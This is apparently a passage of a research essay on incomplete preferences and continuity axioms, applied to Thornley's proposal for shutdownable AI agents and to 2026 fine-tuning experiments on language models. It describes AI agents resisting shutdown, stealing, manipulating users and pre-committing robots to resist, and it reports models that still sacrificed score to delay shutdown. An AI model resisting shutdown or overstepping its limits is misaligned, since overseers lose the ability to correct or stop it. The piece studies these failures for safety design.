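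z − q = [(z − m) + (qₙ − q)] + (m − qₙ).

When n is large, the direction in square brackets is close enough to z − m to be strictly favourable too, by open continuity. The direction m − qₙ is also strictly favourable, and so is the sum of the two directions.

Schmeidler's proof now fails at Step 1, which requires the options strictly better than A or strictly worse than A+ to be the same as those weakly better than A or weakly worse than A+. The lottery with a one-third chance of B and a two-thirds chance of A, at (1, 4/3), is weakly worse than A+, at (1, 3), but not strictly worse, because they tie on u₁. It is also not strictly better than A. The proof assumes that every weak preference is either a strict preference or an indifference, but the weak preference for A+ over this lottery is neither.

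### One relation for all utilities, another for some

We can instead keep the usual definition of strict preference and give the agent two weak preferences, each with its own strict part. Giarlotta and Watson call them rigid and soft. In the career example, x is rigidly preferred to y if *every* utility function gives x at least as high a value, and softly preferred if *some* utility function does.

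The strict part of the soft preference ranks x above y when x is softly preferred to y and y is not softly preferred to x. Then no function gives y at least as high a value as x, so every function gives x a higher value. The rigid preference and this strict part are therefore the same pair of relations that we got from Galaabaatar and Karni's definition with the dream job included.

Giarlotta and Watson's version of Schmeidler's theorem puts closed continuity on the rigid preference and open continuity on the strict soft preference. It assumes that

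- the rigid preference is a preorder, and every rigid preference is also a soft one;
- a rigid preference followed by a soft one, or a soft one followed by a rigid one, gives a soft preference;
- every strict soft preference is also a strict rigid preference.

If the set of options is connected and some option is strictly softly preferred to another, the soft preference is complete under either of two further conditions. The first is that every option is strictly softly better or worse than some other option. The second is that the soft preference is *weakly monotonic*, meaning that x is strictly softly preferred to y whenever x is strictly rigidly preferred to y and there is a third option z such that x is softly preferred to z and z is softly preferred to y, with at least one of these two soft preferences strict. Schmeidler's theorem is the special case in which the rigid and soft preferences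 are identical.

Suppose every option is strictly softly better or worse than some other option, and there is a soft gap between a and b. By the reasoning of Step 2, the options strictly softly worse than both are exactly those rigidly worse than or equal to both. This set is open and closed and does not contain a, so it is empty. Likewise, no option is strictly softly better than both.

Now let z be strictly softly worse than a. Then z can't be softly preferred to b, because a would be too. Nor can b be softly preferred to z, because z would then be strictly worse than both a and b. So there is also a soft gap between z and b. The same holds for any z strictly softly better than a, so the gap with b extends to every option that a chain of strict soft preferences, up or down, can reach from a. These options form an open set, because each lies in the strict upper or lower set of another. The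 options that the chains don't reach also form an open set, for the same reason. Since the set of all options is connected, the chains must reach b, which would then have a gap with itself.

This proof would fail if even one option had no strict soft preferences. Giarlotta and Watson give an example that uses the endless strip of points in the plane whose coordinates add up to between −1 and 1. One point is rigidly preferred to another if both coordinates are at least as high, and strictly softly preferred if both are higher. They add one more option that is comparable only to itself. Going far enough along the strip in either direction approaches this option. The points rigidly better or worse than a given point form bounded triangles, which stay away from the extra option, so both kinds of continuity still hold after it is added. The enlarged set is connected, but the soft preference is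 incomplete.

The three careers don't satisfy this condition either, since no lottery is higher or lower than B on both functions. With the dream job D included, every lottery has another strictly above or below it in the soft preference, so the theorem applies. The soft preference is complete, while the rigid preference still has gaps between A and B and between A+ and B. Here the soft preference's completeness also follows directly from u₁, which ranks one of any two lotteries at least as high as the other. The theorem matters for agents whose preferences aren't defined by utility functions.

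Soft preference is complete here but no longer transitive. A is softly preferred to B because of u₂, and B is softly preferred to A+ because of u₁, but A is not softly preferred to A+. The small-improvement pattern remains, but as intransitive indifference instead of incompleteness.

If the soft preference is weakly monotonic, Giarlotta and Watson show that it is transitive as well as complete. Khan and Uyanık prove a similar result that assumes less about the rigid preference and requires continuity only along some connected path between any two options. But this leaves few gaps in the rigid preference. Suppose A+ is strictly softly preferred to A, and there is a rigid gap between A and B. Neither A nor B is strictly softly preferred to the other, so they are softly indifferent. By transitivity, A+ is strictly softly preferred to B, and therefore rigidly preferred too. So improving A closes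 the gap whenever the improved option is strictly softly preferred to A. The career example keeps more interesting gaps because it isn't weakly monotonic. In that example, x is rigidly better than y, and 0.8x + 0.2B ranks softly between them and strictly above y, but x is not strictly softly better than y.

*Preference Structures* (Nishimura and Ok, 2018) also uses two relations but connects them differently. One contains the comparisons an agent is sure of, such as ten dollars over five, and may be incomplete. The other contains the agent's choices from pairs of options, and is complete but need not be transitive. Unlike a soft preference, it must preserve every strict preference the agent is sure of. For instance, an agent might be sure only when u₁ and u₂ agree, but always choose the lottery with the higher sum u₁ + u₂. The agent would then have to choose x over y, whereas a soft preference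 treats the two as indifferent. Giarlotta and Watson leave open whether their theorem has a counterpart for relations of this kind.

### Is this only a new name for the border?

A sceptic could say that none of this allows anything new. Galaabaatar and Karni's definition reclassifies the open-continuity agent's gap between x and y as a weak preference, but leaves the agent's strict preferences unchanged. If we take only the pairs where x ≿ y holds but y ≿ x does not, we recover the strict preference of the agent with closed continuity, which is as fragile as before. Galaabaatar and colleagues think that fragility and flimsiness can be adapted to models based on strict preference, and this is one way to do it.

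One reply is that choices may reveal only strict preferences. If somebody takes y when x is available, we learn that she doesn't strictly prefer x, but not whether she is indifferent, has a weak preference, or has a gap in her preferences. If we can't observe weak preference directly, we have to define it from strict preference, and we have no special reason to treat the usual link between the two as the right definition.

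Galaabaatar and Karni's definition also does more than rename a gap, because it corresponds to a difference in the agent's strict preferences. Mixing in a 1% chance of the dream job D shows this:

| Pair | Add D to the first option | Add D to the second option |
|---|---|---|
| x and y (x weakly preferred) | prefers the first | no strict preference |
| A and B (gap) | no strict preference | no strict preference |
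| the two lotteries at (1.25, 2.625) (indifference) | prefers the first | prefers the second |

The older description of this agent put the pair x and y in the same category as the pair A and B. An observer who saw only the agent's strict preferences could tell the two pairs apart, and would have a reason to use different words for them.

Defining weak and strict preference separately doesn't help every agent, so the separation is not just a matter of words. If an agent compares two lotteries only when they give the same chance of music, none of its strict preferences is robust, so keeping only the robust ones would leave it with none.

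Rechenauer instead takes loosening the link as a reason to treat weak preference as more fundamental than strict preference. On that view, strict preference needs defining, and it is hard to see what more it could require than that x is at least as good as y and y is not at least as good as x. In the case of the two jobs that differ only in their offices, the agent accepts that the job with the nicer office is at least as good as the other, and that the reverse is false, but still doesn't strictly prefer the job with the nicer office. As a claim about which job is better, this sounds close to a contradiction.

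Defining weak and strict preference separately makes more sense if strict preference means something stronger than "better". Giarlotta and Watson describe a model by Simone Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues in which a *strong* strict preference is one that survives small errors in the specification of both options. If a preference for x over y doesn't survive such errors, the agent can regard x as better without strongly preferring it. But open continuity is then part of what "strong preference" means. It no longer implies that the agent's ordinary judgements of better and worse are robust, which is what made the axiom attractive.

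## What the designer of an agent with preference gaps must give up

Anyone who builds an AI agent with deliberate preference gaps has to decide which axiom the agent will violate. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) raises this question most directly, because it proposes training agents that have no preference about when people shut them down.

If an agent that cares only about making paperclips were indifferent between a short life and a longer one, one extra paperclip in the longer life could lead it to resist shutdown, and one extra in the shorter life could lead it to cause its own shutdown. If it instead had a preference gap between the two lives, it could still lack a preference after either paperclip was added.

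Thornley uses "trajectory" to mean a possible life of the agent up to shutdown. Under his main condition, Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), the agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths. These gaps are harder to close than the one between law and music, because no number of paperclips makes a POST-agent prefer a trajectory of one length to one of a different length.

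Under Thornley's behavioural definition of preference, an agent that has no preference between two options chooses between them at random. An agent with a preference gap between resisting shutdown and allowing it will therefore sometimes resist.

POST is compatible with both kinds of continuity when outcomes are certain, because early and late shutdown form separate components, like legal and musical careers. The conflict arises when lotteries join these components. An agent in the real world can hardly avoid lotteries, because almost everything it does leaves some doubt about when it will be shut down.

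Thornley's own example has two shutdown times:

| | If shut down early | If shut down late |
|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 paperclip (probability 90%) | 3 paperclips (probability 10%) |
| Resist shutdown | 0 paperclips (probability 10%) | 2 paperclips (probability 90%) |

By resisting shutdown, the agent loses one paperclip but makes late shutdown much more likely. An agent that maximizes the expected number of paperclips resists, because it expects 1.8 paperclips if it does and 1.2 if it doesn't. POST covers only trajectories, so it doesn't determine on its own what a POST-agent would do. The designer has to extend it to lotteries.

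### Two designs that keep Independence

Thornley proposes neither of the next two designs. They are toy examples of what a designer can do while keeping Independence and closed continuity.

**Design 1** compares two lotteries only if each shutdown time has the same probability in both, and then prefers the one with the higher expected utility. Its lotteries therefore fall into separate comparability classes, one for each probability distribution over shutdown times. It satisfies Independence, closed continuity and the weak Archimedean axiom.

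As with the raises in law and music, the agent needs an exchange rate between improvements to early and late outcomes, even though it can't compare the outcomes themselves.

Design 1 also has the practical problem of all such classes, because any change in the probability of shutdown creates a preference gap. Few real actions leave that probability exactly unchanged, so the agent would make almost every choice at random, including whether to resist shutdown.

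**Design 2** tolerates small shifts. Let there be two shutdown times, and give every outcome a utility u from 0 to 1. Write U(p) for the expected utility of a lottery p and L(p) for its probability of late shutdown. Then

p ≿ q if and only if U(p) − U(q) ≥ 2|L(p) − L(q)|.

The gain in expected utility must be at least twice the difference in the probability of late shutdown. This rule defines a unanimity preference with two utility functions, one that adds 2 to the utility of every late outcome and one that subtracts 2. The preference is therefore transitive and satisfies Independence and closed continuity.

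The agent always has a preference gap between a sure early outcome and a sure late one. Their probabilities of late shutdown differ by 1, so the agent would prefer one only if its utility were higher by at least 2, and utilities differ by at most 1. Without the upper limit on u, a good enough late outcome would beat an early one, and the agent would have a reason to resist early shutdown.

Now take a late outcome worth 0.8 and another worth 0.5. The agent prefers the first. Mix into it a chance of an early outcome worth 0:

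| Chance of the early outcome | Gain in expected utility | Gain required | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0 | preference |
| 1% | 0.292 | 0.02 | preference |
| 3/28 (about 10.7%) | about 0.214 | about 0.214 | preference, on the border |
| 20% | 0.14 | 0.4 | gap |

If the gain exceeds the requirement, adding a small enough chance of any other outcome doesn't change the preference. Open continuity fails only where a nonzero gain exactly equals the requirement, as it does at 3/28. The weak Archimedean axiom fails there too, since adding even a tiny chance of a late outcome worth 0 would eliminate that preference.

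The designer has the same choices at the border as with the agent that has a preference only when the difference is greater than one. If the designer leaves a gap there, they give up closed continuity instead of open continuity. If they make the agent indifferent there, they keep both but give up transitivity. An agent that is indifferent on the border could trade a late outcome worth 0.8 for a lottery with an expected utility of 0.7 and a 5% chance of early shutdown, and then trade that lottery for a late outcome worth 0.6.

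Under Design 2, the agent never prefers an option that is no better at either shutdown time, however much longer that option would keep it running. A designer would like this property, which holds because moving probability from one shutdown time to the other changes expected utility by at most the probability moved, and the agent requires a gain of twice that much to prefer an option.

But the agent may not prefer the alternative either. If each paperclip in Thornley's example is worth a third of a unit, resisting has an expected utility of 0.6 and allowing has 0.4. The probabilities of late shutdown differ by 0.8, so the agent would need an advantage of 1.6 to prefer either option. The difference is only 0.2, so the agent has a preference gap and will sometimes give up a paperclip to resist.

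A tie-breaking rule could tell the agent to allow shutdown whenever it has a preference gap. The agent would then have to recognize what counts as resisting shutdown, which is hard to specify. Thornley points out that an agent resists if it avoids shutdown by manipulating the user, but not if it avoids shutdown by satisfying him. He proposed POST partly to avoid training agents on such distinctions. Another rule could tell the agent to stick with the status quo, but some sets of options have no obvious one.

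### Preferring what is better at every shutdown time

Thornley wants the agent to prefer allowing shutdown. Conditional on early shutdown, allowing it gives 1 paperclip instead of 0, and conditional on late shutdown, it gives 3 instead of 2. The relevant rule, which he calls Neutrality, applies to two lotteries with the same possible shutdown times, even if their probabilities differ. The agent chooses the first lottery if it finds that lottery at least as good conditional on each time and better conditional on at least one.

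Thornley derives this rule from a more general idea, which he illustrates with free ice cream. If a wheel decides which flavour you get, and you have no preference between any two flavours on it, you wouldn't pay the seller a dollar to bias the wheel. Similarly, an agent with no preference between shutdown times shouldn't give up anything it values to make one of them more likely.

The rule is very strong when it covers lotteries with unequal shutdown probabilities, though the argument for it is appealing. Let e be early shutdown with 1 paperclip and l late shutdown with 3. Allowing shutdown gives e with probability 0.9 and l with probability 0.1. Resisting without losing a paperclip would give e with probability 0.1 and l with probability 0.9. Suppose an agent that resists loses a paperclip only with some probability c. For every positive c, Neutrality implies that the agent prefers to allow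 shutdown. As c shrinks to zero, closed continuity implies that allowing shutdown is at least as good as resisting with no chance of losing a paperclip.

If *allowing* shutdown, rather than resisting it, loses the agent a paperclip with probability c, the same reasoning implies that resisting is at least as good as allowing when neither loses a paperclip. Together with the earlier result, this makes the agent indifferent between the two. Both lotteries contain a 10% chance of e and a 10% chance of l. They differ only in the remaining 80%, which is e in one and l in the other, so Independence implies that e ∼ l, which closes the preference gap.

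The argument that the agent is indifferent between e and l does not depend on the number of paperclips, so the agent must also be indifferent between l and an early outcome with 2 paperclips. By transitivity, it is then indifferent between that outcome and e, which has only 1 paperclip. But the agent prefers 2 paperclips to 1 when shutdown comes at the same time. So no agent with preferences like these can satisfy Neutrality, transitivity, Independence and closed continuity together.

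Restricting Neutrality to lotteries with equal shutdown probabilities removes the conflict, and both toy designs satisfy the restricted version. But that version does not apply to a choice between resisting and allowing shutdown, which matters because the two options have different shutdown probabilities.

One might hope to save the full rule by giving up closed continuity. That doesn't work, as an example in one of Thornley's own footnotes shows. Consider an agent that makes money for its user and ranks lotteries with the same shutdown time by expected dollars:

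- X gives $1 with early shutdown (80%) or $6 with late shutdown (20%).
- Y gives $1 with early shutdown (20%) or $5 with late shutdown (80%).
- Z gives $1 with late shutdown for certain.

| Lottery | If shut down early | Average if shut down late |
|---|---|---|
| X | $1 | $6 |
| Y | $1 | $5 |
| half X, half Z | $1 | about $1.83 |
| half Y, half Z | $1 | about $2.78 |

By Neutrality, the agent prefers X to Y. But it also prefers the mixture of Y and Z to the mixture of X and Z, which violates Independence. The preference reverses because X rarely ends in late shutdown. Once Z is mixed in, most of the late outcomes come from Z, and X's $6 hardly affects the average. The argument uses no continuity axiom, so such an agent must violate Independence whatever else its designer gives up.

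### The theorem without full Independence

Thornley accepts this. His main theorem keeps Neutrality and transitivity, and it keeps all the standard axioms of expected utility, including completeness and Independence, among lotteries with a single shutdown time. What it drops is Independence across shutdown times. The theorem's conclusion, which he calls Neutrality+, is that when X and Y have the same finite set of possible shutdown times, the agent chooses X over Y if

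Σ uᵢ(Xᵢ) > Σ uᵢ(Yᵢ).

Here Xᵢ is what X gives conditional on shutdown at time i, and uᵢ is the agent's utility function for that time. The probabilities of the shutdown times don't appear in the formula. The agent acts like an expected utility maximizer that is certain it can't affect those probabilities.

To put the utility functions on a common scale, the designer trains the agent to be indifferent between two lotteries. One is a coin toss between $1 with early shutdown and nothing with late shutdown. The other is a coin toss between nothing with early shutdown and $1 with late shutdown. A dollar then counts equally whether shutdown comes early or late.

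The proof starts with a lottery X that has a higher total than Y but is worse at some shutdown time. By Neutrality, the agent prefers X to a slightly worse lottery that makes all the times equally likely. The proof then moves small amounts of utility in this lottery from one time to another until the lottery is better than Y at some time and at least as good at all the others. The common scale makes the agent indifferent to each move. By Neutrality, the agent prefers the resulting lottery to Y, so by transitivity it prefers X to Y.

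The moves require a weak form of Independence, which Thornley calls Indifference Between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries. Under this condition, if lotteries X and Y give each shutdown time the same probability, the agent is indifferent between X and Y exactly when it is indifferent between any mixture of X with Z and the same mixture of Y with Z.

Even this is too strong as he states it. If we mix each of the two coin tosses that set the common scale half-and-half with a sure early shutdown that pays nothing, the weak axiom implies that the agent is still indifferent between them. But the first mixture pays an average of 1/3 of a dollar conditional on early shutdown and nothing conditional on late shutdown, while the second pays nothing if early and a dollar if late. These conditional averages add up to 1/3 for the first mixture and 1 for the second, so Neutrality+ implies a strict preference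 for the second.

The theorem still holds under a weaker assumption, because the proof uses the axiom only when Z either shares no shutdown times with X and Y or gives the same probabilities to the same times. In those cases the axiom agrees with Neutrality+.

Thornley's agent also violates both kinds of continuity, though only where a shutdown time has probability zero. He argues that the agent should have no preference between two lotteries unless they have exactly the same possible shutdown times. His argument uses six options whose results depend on which of three equally likely states occurs:

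| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $3, early | $3, early | $3, early |
| B | $2, early | $2, early | $5, late |
| C | $1, early | $4, late | $4, late |
| D | $3, late | $3, late | $3, late |
| E | $5, early | $2, late | $2, late |
| F | $4, early | $4, early | $1, late |

A gives a better result than B in two of the three states, and in the third the agent has a preference gap between the results. The same is true of B and C, of C and D, and so on around to F and A, though which two states favour the first option varies. If this pattern were always enough for the agent to prefer the first option, its preferences would form a cycle. So Thornley rules out preferences between options such as A and B, where late shutdown is possible under one and impossible under the other.

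The agent's preferences violate continuity in two ways. The agent prefers $3 with early shutdown to $2 with early shutdown, but adding any chance of late shutdown to the first option creates a preference gap between the two, which violates open continuity. By Neutrality, the agent also prefers $3 with early shutdown, plus a small chance of some late outcome, to a coin toss between $2 with early shutdown and the same late outcome. This holds however small the chance is, but when it is zero there is a preference gap, which violates closed continuity.

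Thornley answers that competent agents never assign probability zero to a shutdown time. An agent that did, and that updated its beliefs in the standard way, could never raise that probability, whatever it observed, and it might accept a bet that would ruin it if shutdown came at that time. So every choice in deployment should be between lotteries with the same possible shutdown times. Thornley notes that Neutrality+ makes the agent's preferences complete for such choices. He used to call his idea the Incomplete Preferences Proposal, which he now considers a terrible name.

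The theorems explain why the gaps disappear. The lotteries that give every shutdown time some positive probability form a connected set, and on that set the total utility in Neutrality+ varies continuously with the probabilities. The agent's preferences therefore satisfy both of Schmeidler's conditions, so they must be complete on that set. Designers use the gaps in training to teach the agent to ignore shutdown probabilities, and the agent then ignores them even though it has no gaps between the options it actually faces.

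### What ignoring shutdown probabilities costs

An agent that ignores the probability of shutdown will do so even when people would want it to be careful. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent can work legally for $1 or steal $2. Either way, it earns another $100 if it isn't shut down early. The probability of early shutdown is 1% if the agent works and 99% if it steals. Working yields $100 on average and stealing yields $3, but the agent steals, because stealing earns it a dollar more given either shutdown time.

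Thornley replies that such an agent at least lets people shut it down. They can then retrain it to care about the law and try again. This is a reasonable answer if the harm can be undone, but less so if a single reckless action could do great damage.

The agent's investments don't respond to the risk of early shutdown either. Suppose it can add $1 to the user's account now, or $3 later if it is still running. With the common scale above, it chooses to wait whether the chance of early shutdown is 1% or 99%. Thornley criticizes earlier proposals by Stuart Armstrong and Koen Holtman because their agents would invest even when shutdown was very likely to come first. Under his own proposal, the designer can adjust the scale so that the agent acts as if early shutdown had some chosen probability. But training fixes that probability, and the agent won't revise it when it learns that shutdown is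 imminent.

Violating Independence has another drawback, which researchers on shutdown call managing the news. Suppose an agent is about to see a coin toss. On one result, it will earn nothing more and shut down late. On the other, it will probably be shut down early, but will earn $3 more if it isn't. It can build a robot now that will resist shutdown if the second result occurs. This raises the agent's average earnings conditional on late shutdown from $2.50 to about $3.33, because late shutdown is now more likely to come with the extra $3. The agent therefore builds the robot if it is free, even though it wouldn't pay anything to resist shutdown after seeing the coin.

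Thornley expects the cost of building robots to discourage this. In this example, his agent declines if the robot costs $1 but would pay up to about 42 cents. Thornley adds that the agent would choose the cheapest method, which is unlikely to be secret, so people could notice and intervene. He gives a similar answer to the worry that agents that violate Independence can be exploited and might change their own preferences to prevent this.

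Neutrality also does not apply when resisting is better conditional on some shutdown time. An agent that resists and is still running might take its survival as evidence of its own power, and expect to make ten paperclips where it would otherwise have made two. If a paperclip counts equally at both times, Neutrality+ then favours resisting. Thornley replies that surviving after very little resistance would be even better evidence of power, so the agent would resist only feebly.

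Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that neutral agents lose performance. Suppose a game lasts two steps, but the agent can press a button that adds three more, which is long enough to collect an extra coin. An ordinary agent learns to press the button, but a neutral one presses it only some of the time, and its loss grows without limit as we add coins that it can reach only in the longer game. Thorstad compares neutral agents to someone who argues that he shouldn't pay his taxes because he will be richer if he hasn't paid, whether or not he goes to jail.

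The tax argument is bad because the taxpayer prefers staying out of jail, and the comparison leaves this out. The neutral agent has no preference for running longer, so it isn't making a mistake by its own preferences. But its users may well want it to run longer, and they bear the loss. Thorstad also argues that the standard arguments for expecting catastrophic resistance to shutdown need substantial further assumptions. If he is right, making the agent neutral may not be worth that loss.

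A designer could also give up continuity far more drastically. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats shutdown as part of a game in which a machine tries to satisfy human preferences, and attaches a shutdown instruction to every act. One simple non-Archimedean agent would put obeying that instruction first and use everything else only to break ties. Like the agent that considers money only to break ties in the probability of death, it would give up any amount of other value for the slightest increase in the chance of obeying.

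The main options are these:

| Axiom dropped | Design | What survives | Cost in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open continuity, for every strict preference | Design 1 | Independence, closed continuity, the weak Archimedean axiom | Almost every real choice is random, including whether to resist shutdown |
| Open continuity, on the border only | Design 2 | Independence, closed continuity | Large shifts in shutdown probability open gaps, so the agent may pay to resist |
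| Closed continuity, on the border only | Design 2 with gaps on the border | Independence, open continuity | The same, and the agent loses its preferences on the border |
| Transitivity | Design 2 with indifference on the border | Independence, both kinds of continuity | The same, and a series of trades can leave the agent worse off |
| Independence, and both kinds of continuity where a shutdown time has probability zero | Thornley's Neutrality+ | Transitivity, and expected utility within each shutdown time | The agent won't pay to resist if it gains nothing at any shutdown time, but it is reckless about shutdown and may commit itself in advance to resisting |

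### What the experiments test

In the most recent experiments, reported in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents to collect coins in small grid worlds and fine-tuned two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on written choices. Their method gives the agent less reward each time it repeats a trajectory length it has already chosen, which encourages it to vary the length at random while still collecting as much as possible within each length.

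On new tasks of the same kind, both language models chose short and long trajectories almost equally often, and almost always picked the best option of the length they chose. The grid-world agents scored 11% or 18% higher on usefulness than agents with an ordinary reward, depending on the training algorithm. But the usefulness measure compares an agent only with the best it could have done in the length it chose, so these results don't answer Thorstad. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the total number of coins would be closer to what people mean by usefulness, but an agent that did well on that measure would have to prefer longer trajectories.

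In one test directly relevant to the choice between designs, the researchers gave 500 choices between lotteries to language models that had seen only sure outcomes in training. In each choice, a model could make later shutdown more likely by accepting a lower score conditional on every shutdown time. Doing so always raised the expected score. Neutrality implies that a model should never do this. Design 1 would have a preference gap in every such case, and Design 2 would have one whenever the loss was small compared with the shift in probability.

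| | Qwen, before training | Qwen, after | Llama, before training | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of influencing shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Share of choices where influencing was the likeliest option | 59% | 1% | 53% | 0% |

Training on sure outcomes thus changed how the models chose between lotteries in the direction that Thornley predicted. But the trained models still made sacrifices to delay shutdown in about a quarter of cases, whereas Neutrality requires the probability of doing so to be zero. On Thornley's behavioural definition, a model that chooses an option 30% of the time has no preference against it. The trained models fall somewhere between agents that satisfy Neutrality and agents that simply have a preference gap.

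The researchers also tested choices in which the models could influence shutdown without giving anything up. Qwen split almost evenly, while Llama remained reluctant. This is the limiting case of the argument in which the models give up less and less to influence shutdown. Without a small-improvement test, though, an even split could mean either indifference or a preference gap.

None of these tests checks Independence or continuity. No finite set of choices can refute continuity by itself, but an experimenter could test Independence by offering a trained model a choice between Thornley's X and Y, and then a choice between their mixtures with Z. If the model reliably chose X over Y but the mixture with Y over the mixture with X, it would violate Independence in the way his theorem predicts.
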